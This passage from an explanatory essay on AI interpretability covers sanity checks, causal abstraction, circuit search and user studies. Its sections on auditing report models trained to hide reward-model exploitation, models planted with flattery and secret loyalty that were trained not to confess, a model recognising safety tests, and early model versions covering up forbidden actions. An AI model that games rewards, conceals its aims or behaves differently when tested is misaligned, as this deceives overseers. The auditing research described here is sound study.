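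| Sufficiency | the named parts still produce the output after researchers remove the rest |
| Prediction | it correctly forecasts the network's behaviour on inputs that nobody used to construct it |
| Uniqueness | no rival account does equally well on the other tests |

A part can be necessary without being sufficient. In network A, h2 is necessary when both inputs are 1, but not sufficient, because the output is −2 when h1 is 0. A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network contains two copies of network A and switches its output on when either copy does, each copy is sufficient, but deleting just one changes nothing. A test of necessity therefore misses both copies. Self-repair in language models can cause the same problem.

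The results also depend on how researchers remove a part. They may set its value to 0, to its average, or to its value from another run (patching). On the input (1, 0), h2 is already 0, so setting it to 0 has no effect. Setting it to 0.25, its average over the four possible inputs, lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, which makes h2 look important on an input where it was inactive. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) therefore gives separate definitions for circuits found by deleting parts and circuits found by patching them. It also distinguishes local circuits, which account for the output on one input, from global circuits, which account for it on all inputs.

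A prediction test is harder to pass by luck, especially when the prediction is surprising. OpenAI correctly predicted that long lists would confuse its bracket-counting circuit. The label "both inputs are on" for h2 failed such a test on the input (2, 0).

### Saliency maps of random networks

In a control experiment, researchers apply a method where there is nothing for it to find. Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran such experiments on saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map must change with the weights to be useful for finding the network's faults. In the simple model f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

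Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures so that a network trained on them could not learn any real connection between picture and label. Some popular methods produced much the same maps despite these changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that a map resembling the output of an edge detector may look coherent but have nothing to do with the network's decision.

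Network A shows how a method can ignore weights. Guided backpropagation sends signals backward through the network, as in an ordinary gradient calculation, but discards negative signals at every ReLU. When both inputs are 1, the signal reaching h1 is 1 and the signal reaching h2 is −2. The method discards the −2 and gives each input a score of +1. The real gradient for each input is −1, so raising either input lowers the output. The scores would be the same if the weight on h2 were −50 instead of −2.

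Most gradient methods do better than this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it compared that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. For integrated gradients, one of these methods, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. However, passing is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because the noise would change with the weights.

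Failing the test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. Guided backpropagation can therefore serve as a rough guide to which parts of a picture a network uses, but it can still get the direction of an effect wrong, as it does for network A.

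### Readable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies from before training and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. They also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that its activations had no consistent connection with the text.

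The researchers trained autoencoders on all these versions and sampled 100 features from each. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in a text had activated that feature. In the largest Pythia model, the labels worked about as well for the random versions as for the trained one, while those for the version that received noise scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

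A random network has learned nothing, yet it turns the token "Tuesday" into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in them. Heap and colleagues suspect that language already consists of many rarely occurring items and that random weights preserve or even strengthen this pattern. They also found a difference that the usual score does not capture. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

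*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The main tests used Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the formula that determines which activations switch a feature on stayed random, apart from its threshold. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

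The researchers compared how well these versions reconstructed activations and how well people could use them to edit facts. In one test, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen activation formula |
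|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The two rows come from different autoencoder designs. Labels for the soft-frozen features were also nearly as accurate as those for the fully trained ones, at 0.88 against 0.90. The editing result is the most troubling, because features that are merely readable were supposed to fail when tested by intervention.

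The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, though. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn about 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a real feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions. The soft-frozen autoencoder may therefore have learned a good deal. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse in both rows of the table. But when the researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a concept such as sentiment, a frozen direction reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a trained one. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match a concept by chance.

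A label's accuracy score can overstate how well it identifies a rare feature in ordinary text. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. Suppose a label scores 0.90 because it is right 90% of the time on both kinds of text, and the feature is active in one ordinary text out of 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, the label would correctly select 90 and wrongly select 9,990. Fewer than 1% of the selected texts would activate the feature.

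### Rival accounts of the same network

Even if an account passes every test of necessity and sufficiency and would fail on a random network, another account may do just as well. Network A has two accounts that are hard to tell apart if its output is treated only as "on" (above 0) or "off". In the familiar one, h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 subtracts two. In the other, h1 only detects that at least one input is on, and h2 blocks the output when both are.

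With inputs of 0 and 1, patching can produce six combinations of hidden states:

| h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | Output | At least one on, no veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | on | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | on | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | off | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | off | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | off | no |

Both accounts give the right output in every row. They differ on whether the difference between an h1 of 1 and an h1 of 2 matters. Someone who could read the exact output would see the 2 in the third row and prefer the counting account, but no patch can distinguish the two accounts if its result is only "on" or "off".

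In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for such rival explanations. They trained networks on simple logical functions, like the one network A computes, and used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several different circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. When they started from possible algorithms instead, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and a single algorithm could pass them at more than one place in the network.

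Méloux and colleagues leave open how much it matters that conflicting accounts can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be content with any account that allows it. But someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer has a problem if it counted according to one account and did not according to another. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to pass several different kinds of test, which would eliminate some rivals but not necessarily all of them.

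### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these causal tests is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. In the veto account of network A, for instance, any h1 above 0 maps to "at least one on". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability and warns researchers in that field against "just-so" stories unconnected with a model's workings.

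The definition doesn't specify what kind of map to use. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it.

The proof depends on two facts about typical networks. First, different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so a sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input from the activations and calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have. Second, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the network give that answer. When researchers patch a variable, the map can therefore translate the change into a pattern that produces the required answer. The intervention succeeds even though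 the map, rather than the network, has carried out the algorithm.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and the algorithm they tested first determines the order in which two names appear. They used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. On examples not used to train the map, they measured the share of interventions after which the network gave the answer the algorithm predicted. With a flexible map, this share reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

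With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only after full training, so the linear restriction separates a network that has learned the task from one that has not. But it also assumes that networks store information linearly, and the evidence that language models represent days of the week as loops suggests that this assumption sometimes fails. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map may be. Researchers can at least report results for several kinds of map and show how each performs on a random network.

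### The cost of searching

Even with agreed tests, someone has to find the circuit that passes them. SmartCredit has 1,280 neurons, which can form about 3 × 10²⁴ different groups of ten. A computer testing a billion groups per second would need about 100 million years to try them all, and the right circuit might have more than ten neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that for many versions of the problem, no alternative to trying every group is efficient in every case, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit for one input is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Finding the smallest circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, because checking a candidate requires a difficult search for an input on which it fails. Limiting the network's depth doesn't generally help, and for many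 of these problems no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, but trained networks may be easier to analyze. Some more modest questions can also be answered quickly. For example, a researcher can delete neurons one after another until the output changes. The group that remained just before the change is sufficient for that input, and the last neuron deleted is indispensable to the group. The group may be far larger than it needs to be, and deleting in another order could give a different one. So when a fast method finds a circuit in a large model, there is no guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

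*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering a biological or artificial circuit as finding the smallest interventions that would produce a desired change in its behaviour. It shows that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can do this for every system, however long it runs. The argument uses Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The result rules out only a universal method, since the paper also describes familiar systems that can be reverse engineered in this sense.

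### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Researchers can also test methods on a system that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record the activity of every transistor. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

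The researchers began by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game from starting. The remaining 385 were needed by some games but not others, including some that only Donkey Kong needed. These results were correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, which one game may happen to need while starting up and another may not.

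Recording activity was misleading in a different way. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as a cell in the visual system might. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly connected with brightness. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions found some real connections, such as the effect of the registers (small stores for numbers) on the accumulator, which holds results, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip processes information.

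An electrical engineer would explain the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction, decodes it, activates the right circuits and stores the result. None of the methods produced anything like this explanation, although the researchers had complete data. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can choose inputs that isolate one task. But they also switch off parts and look for units that respond to a concept, and a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature could be as misleading as a Donkey Kong transistor.

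### Networks with known mechanisms

Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists test their methods on systems with known workings before relying on them elsewhere. Researchers can build neural networks of this kind. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2023, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program might count how often each token occurs in a text. Researchers then apply a circuit-finding method to the weights and compare the circuit it finds with the program.

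Weights made this way are much tidier than trained weights, so a method could succeed on them and fail on an ordinary model. To reduce this problem, Rohan Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, in 2024. They trained each network to do a task, to respond to interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and to keep parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The weights come from training, but researchers still know which circuit a method should find.

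Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test for features. They invented 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They gave four sparse autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When all the features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (only 3 of the 3,200 in one case), although their reconstructions still captured about 67% of the variance.

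In a more realistic version, some features were common and many were rare. All four designs captured about 71% of the variance, but the best one recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. These results suggest that a rare and dangerous tendency in a model would be hard to find. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to make the task harder.

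Games provide somewhat encouraging evidence, because researchers know the board position at every move. Heap and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A network has to compute a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, because the text of the moves doesn't contain it the way a sentence contains the word "Tuesday". Finding such a concept is therefore better evidence of learning.

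### Approximate explanations

Supporters of the internal view can reply that scientists rarely have complete or exact explanations. Fleisher's defence of idealized models applies to circuits as well as to LIME. An autoencoder that loses some information, or a circuit that accounts for most of a behaviour, may be no worse than a gas law that ignores the size of molecules. The reply also makes the results about computational difficulty less important, since biologists can explain a reflex without finding the smallest possible set of cells.

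Calling rival accounts approximations helps only when they are compatible. Engineers can describe the same chip in terms of transistors or in terms of adders and registers, and both descriptions are true. But the counting and veto accounts of network A describe the same two neurons at the same level, and they are incompatible claims about what the network uses. Calling both approximations does not settle which is closer to the truth.

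The reply also does not address the failures on random networks. Physicists accept the gas law because it fits gases and would not fit arbitrary numbers. A feature label that scores equally well on an untrained model, or a map that matches any algorithm to any network, does not meet that condition, even if its error on the trained model is small.

An approximation also needs known limits, as the gas law has. A circuit in SmartCredit would need a measured error for different groups of applicants, such as "within 10 points of the real score for 95% of applicants over thirty". Lucie would still have to find out whether she was among the 5% for whom the error is larger.

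## Whether internal explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can describe a network faithfully and still not help the person who reads it. A loan officer could study a correct account of how SmartCredit works and keep making the same mistakes. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to observe what people do with them.

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people who use a model's advice to make decisions, experts who hope to learn from a network, and auditors who search a model for hidden behaviour. There is more evidence about decision-makers than about either of the other groups, but most of it concerns external explanations or very simple models.

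### A formula for apartment prices

The best-known experiments used a model so simple that all its inner workings fitted on a screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features of an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for all but one, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people could see of the model.

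This was a favourable test for the internal view because the coefficients were a complete and accurate account of the model, which nobody has for a large network.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better than the others at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have made their own estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate, since the model was more accurate than the participants on those apartments.

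Seeing the formula also made participants worse at correcting one kind of error. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not.

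Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and their later experiments support this. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointed out the odd layout, and the difference between participants who saw the formula and those who saw a black box almost disappeared. A better display can therefore prevent the harm, but the coefficients still gave people no clear advantage in spotting errors.

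The participants were laypeople who had practised on a few apartments. A bank employee who worked with one formula for years might learn where it goes wrong. But the result shows that even a correct and complete view of the mechanism doesn't automatically improve decisions.

### Trust and joint performance

Later reviews cover many more tasks and models. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options with or without an AI system's help. People who received both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who received no help, but that benefit could come from the predictions alone. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received predictions without explanations.

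If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the difference was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, which chance could explain, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference among explanations that list influential inputs, those that give counterfactuals, and those that show similar cases.

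Users' trust in a system is also only weakly related to how explainable the system is. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between the two. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies also measured trust in different ways, from questionnaires to interviews, and the pooled figure doesn't show whether the systems deserved that trust.

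Trusting a system that is wrong can do harm. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that people with explanation interfaces relied too heavily on an AI system's advice, and attributes this partly to their improved understanding and greater trust. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (2026), Matschak, Ilja and colleagues studied 200 people doing a price classification task with AI support. Explanations directly reduced what the researchers call negative consultations, roughly the cases in which consulting the AI does harm, but they also increased people's trust in the system's competence, which worked against this reduction.

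The explanations may have been too shallow. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which did little to help users make sense of the AI. Systems that let users interact with the AI and adapt it helped most, but they were the rarest.

The explanations Haag compared do not include features or circuits from inside a network. Nobody has fairly tested these internal explanations with decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that a circuit would help a loan officer, who would have less time to study it than the researchers who found it.

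### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Experts have more time, and they know enough to use an idea that nobody has put into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero's neural network. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations.

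The researchers looked for concepts in the form of directions in the network's activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and weaker lines it rejects. At every step of these lines, the researchers required a direction v to satisfy

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ is the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a weaker one. Of the directions that meet this condition, the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. This direction should represent something that the preferred line contains more of. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

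Most directions they found this way were of little use, so they filtered them twice. For the first filter, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of those left.

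Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three phases. Each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
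| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters because the advanced pawn weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The grandmaster who trained on the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

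In other cases, the players did not learn. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that involves valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right pawn advance in a puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played a different one, perhaps because they preferred familiar strategies.

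Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But a simple calculation across the 13 concepts must give a standard error of at least 0.3, because the changes are whole puzzles and some are negative. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error instead of seven times, which is still suggestive but much less certain.

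Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge some of its weaknesses. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The student network learned much less when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied such positions. It therefore remains unclear whether choosing the puzzles by looking inside the network made any difference for the grandmasters.

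The grandmasters also never saw a description of any concept. The researchers offer rough summaries of the concepts, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that these may oversimplify. So the study gives some evidence that people can learn from a network's internal states, though the grandmasters did so through examples of its play. This is only partial success under a strict version of the internal view, which requires an understandable account of the states themselves.

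### A discovery claim from medicine

In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops AI for brain diseases, announced that they had used interpretability to find a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of illness, for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente's network analyses DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. When the companies examined how it recognised Alzheimer's, they found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier from those lengths and reported that it still performed well on a separate group of patients.

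This result is closer than the chess study to what a scientist wants, because other laboratories can measure fragment lengths without using the network. However, the claim comes from the two companies that made and studied the model. A usable blood test would need independent trials to confirm the difference and rule out other causes, such as age or medication. Until then, the lengths are a candidate biomarker found with the help of an internal explanation.

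### Auditors and hidden behaviour

An auditor looking inside a model does not know in advance what there is to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic staged such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this aim. For instance, the model had learned that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it.

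The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the behaviour, and searches through that data. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered. Searching a model's training documents can expose an objective without explaining the network's internal states. With one model and four teams, luck and skill could also have affected the outcome.

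*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger scale. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

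The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
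| Many raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's turn | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools helped with some of the easier models. With models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference when auditing models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little with any kind of model.

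These figures measure what an auditor achieves with a tool, which may be less than what the tool reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. The agent used them too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People had the same trouble with the visible apartment formula. A more capable auditor might get more from internal tools, and the results for Haiku 4.5 cannot show how human experts would do.

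### Artificial test models

To score an audit, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours are already known, so they plant the behaviours themselves. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that this can damage the models and distort the comparison between tools. In one published collection, researchers had trained models to follow a hidden rule when answering "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether to buy a certain car. The training also made the models worse at ordinary conversation and changed how they reasoned. A model that had learned to answer in one word gave no reasons when asked for them.

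Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another rather than copy a target. In general, the more ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its hidden rule. Among 19 models from another collection, those that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to be easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76). An experiment on damaged models may therefore make the logit lens look worse than it is.

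The distortion can also favour internal methods. Training on a narrow behaviour may leave an obvious trace in the activations, which then reveals the behaviour too easily. To reduce both problems, Wang and colleagues mix the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

The planted behaviour is at full strength at q = 1 and gone at q = 0. Values in between may preserve most of the behaviour with less damage. The researchers also planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and again found that success in detecting a bias varied with how the model was trained.

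These results are mostly correlations, and the models in the two older collections have one or two billion parameters. The results are a reason to check the ranking in *AuditBench* on models whose flaws nobody planted, but they do not show that the ranking is wrong.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to report such checks on their own models in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The clearest case is still the experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. They found evidence that the model's perfect safety results depended partly on recognising the tests, which they could not have learned from the results alone.

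The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that early versions of the model occasionally took actions they were not supposed to take and tried to cover them up. Anthropic's researchers found that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even when the model's written reasoning left its aim unclear.

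The actions were visible in the model's behaviour, and the features added evidence about whether the model represented those actions as something to hide. That evidence depends on the accuracy of the feature labels, which can be more specific than the features they describe. In both system cards, Anthropic used its own methods on its own model, so outsiders must rely on the company's choice of cases.

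### Simpler methods

A tool that helps its users may still be a poor choice if an easier one works as well. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with a simpler method for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that differed from its training examples. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar prompts. After these results, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

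In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoders are useful for probing. They used 113 datasets and created conditions in which a list of meaningful features ought to help, such as very few training examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder features outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each task did not consistently improve the results.

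*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts in two of Google's Gemma models and of steering the models towards those concepts. Asking for the concept in a prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtract its average activations on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

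Defenders have replied that some of this failure came from choosing the wrong features. Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguished features that are active when a text mentions a concept from features that make the model write about that concept, since a feature can do one without the other. When they selected features by their effect on the output, steering with autoencoders improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

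Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) gave a more general defence of autoencoders, arguing that they are suited to discovering unknown concepts and that the unfavourable comparisons concern concepts researchers already know. A linear probe for harmful intent, for example, needs examples of harmful prompts. Someone who doesn't know what a model has learned cannot collect such examples, but can still browse a list of the autoencoder's features.

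This is a fair objection to the probing experiments and to *AxBench*. It is weaker against *AuditBench*, where the auditor had to find an unknown behaviour and autoencoders still added little. By contrast, human teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues used autoencoders and succeeded, though they also had the training data. A more informative experiment than either would give human auditors the weights but no training data, and compare them with equally skilled auditors who had only a good set of prompts.

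| Who used the explanation | What they gained | How strong the design is |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Better predictions of what a simple model would do, but little or no improvement in their decisions | Strong for the explanations tested: randomised experiments with thousands of people. They did not test features or circuits |
| Chess grandmasters | More puzzles solved after studying examples chosen from AlphaZero's internal states | Weak: four players and no control group |
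| Medical researchers | A candidate biomarker for Alzheimer's disease | Not yet established: the companies' own claim |
| Human auditors | Three of four teams found a hidden objective | Limited: one model, and the successful teams had training data as well as weights |
| An AI auditor | A modest gain on some of the easier models, smaller than the gain from better prompts | Many repeated trials, but with planted behaviours and a small AI model as the auditor |
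| Developers | Evidence that good test results depended partly on recognising the tests | A direct intervention, but by the developer on its own model |

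## The argument that reasons are not found inside the network

Suppose researchers had a complete and accurate account of every circuit in SmartCredit. Cappelen and Dever, who invented Lucie's story, doubt that it would tell her why she cannot have the loan. Better tools would not remove the doubt, because it comes from a view about what reasons are. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

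1. Explaining a decision means giving the reasons for it.
2. Reasons have content. The reason "she often paid late" is about late payments.
3. Factors outside a system, such as its training history and the way people use it, determine the content of its states.
4. People explain their own actions while knowing nothing about the computations in their brains.
5. So a search of a network's structure will not yield the reasons for its outputs.

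Philosophers call the third premise externalism about content, where the content of a state is what it is about, or what it represents as true. If the argument succeeds, features and circuits could show how SmartCredit calculated 550 but not why it rejected Lucie.

### How a credit score gets its meaning

The version of externalism that Cappelen and Dever apply to SmartCredit comes from Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*. Kripke noticed that many people can say only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description fits many other physicists, but these people still refer to Feynman when they use his name. In Kripke's explanation, someone gave Feynman the name, and it then passed from speaker to speaker. A person at the end of this chain refers to Feynman because of the chain, regardless of what is in her head.

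Words for kinds of things work similarly. "Gold" refers, roughly, to the substance that nearly all of certain early samples were made of. People could refer to gold without knowing its atomic number, and a few pieces of pyrite among the samples would not have changed what the word referred to.

Kripke's account relies on human intentions. Someone intends to name a baby, and later speakers intend to use the name as they heard it. Since SmartCredit presumably has no intentions, Cappelen and Dever remove the specifically human parts of the account and keep its structure. In what they call AI Anchoring, training replaces the naming ceremony. SmartCredit's training on the scores of past applicants ties the output 550 to creditworthiness, without anyone having to find a neuron that means "creditworthy".

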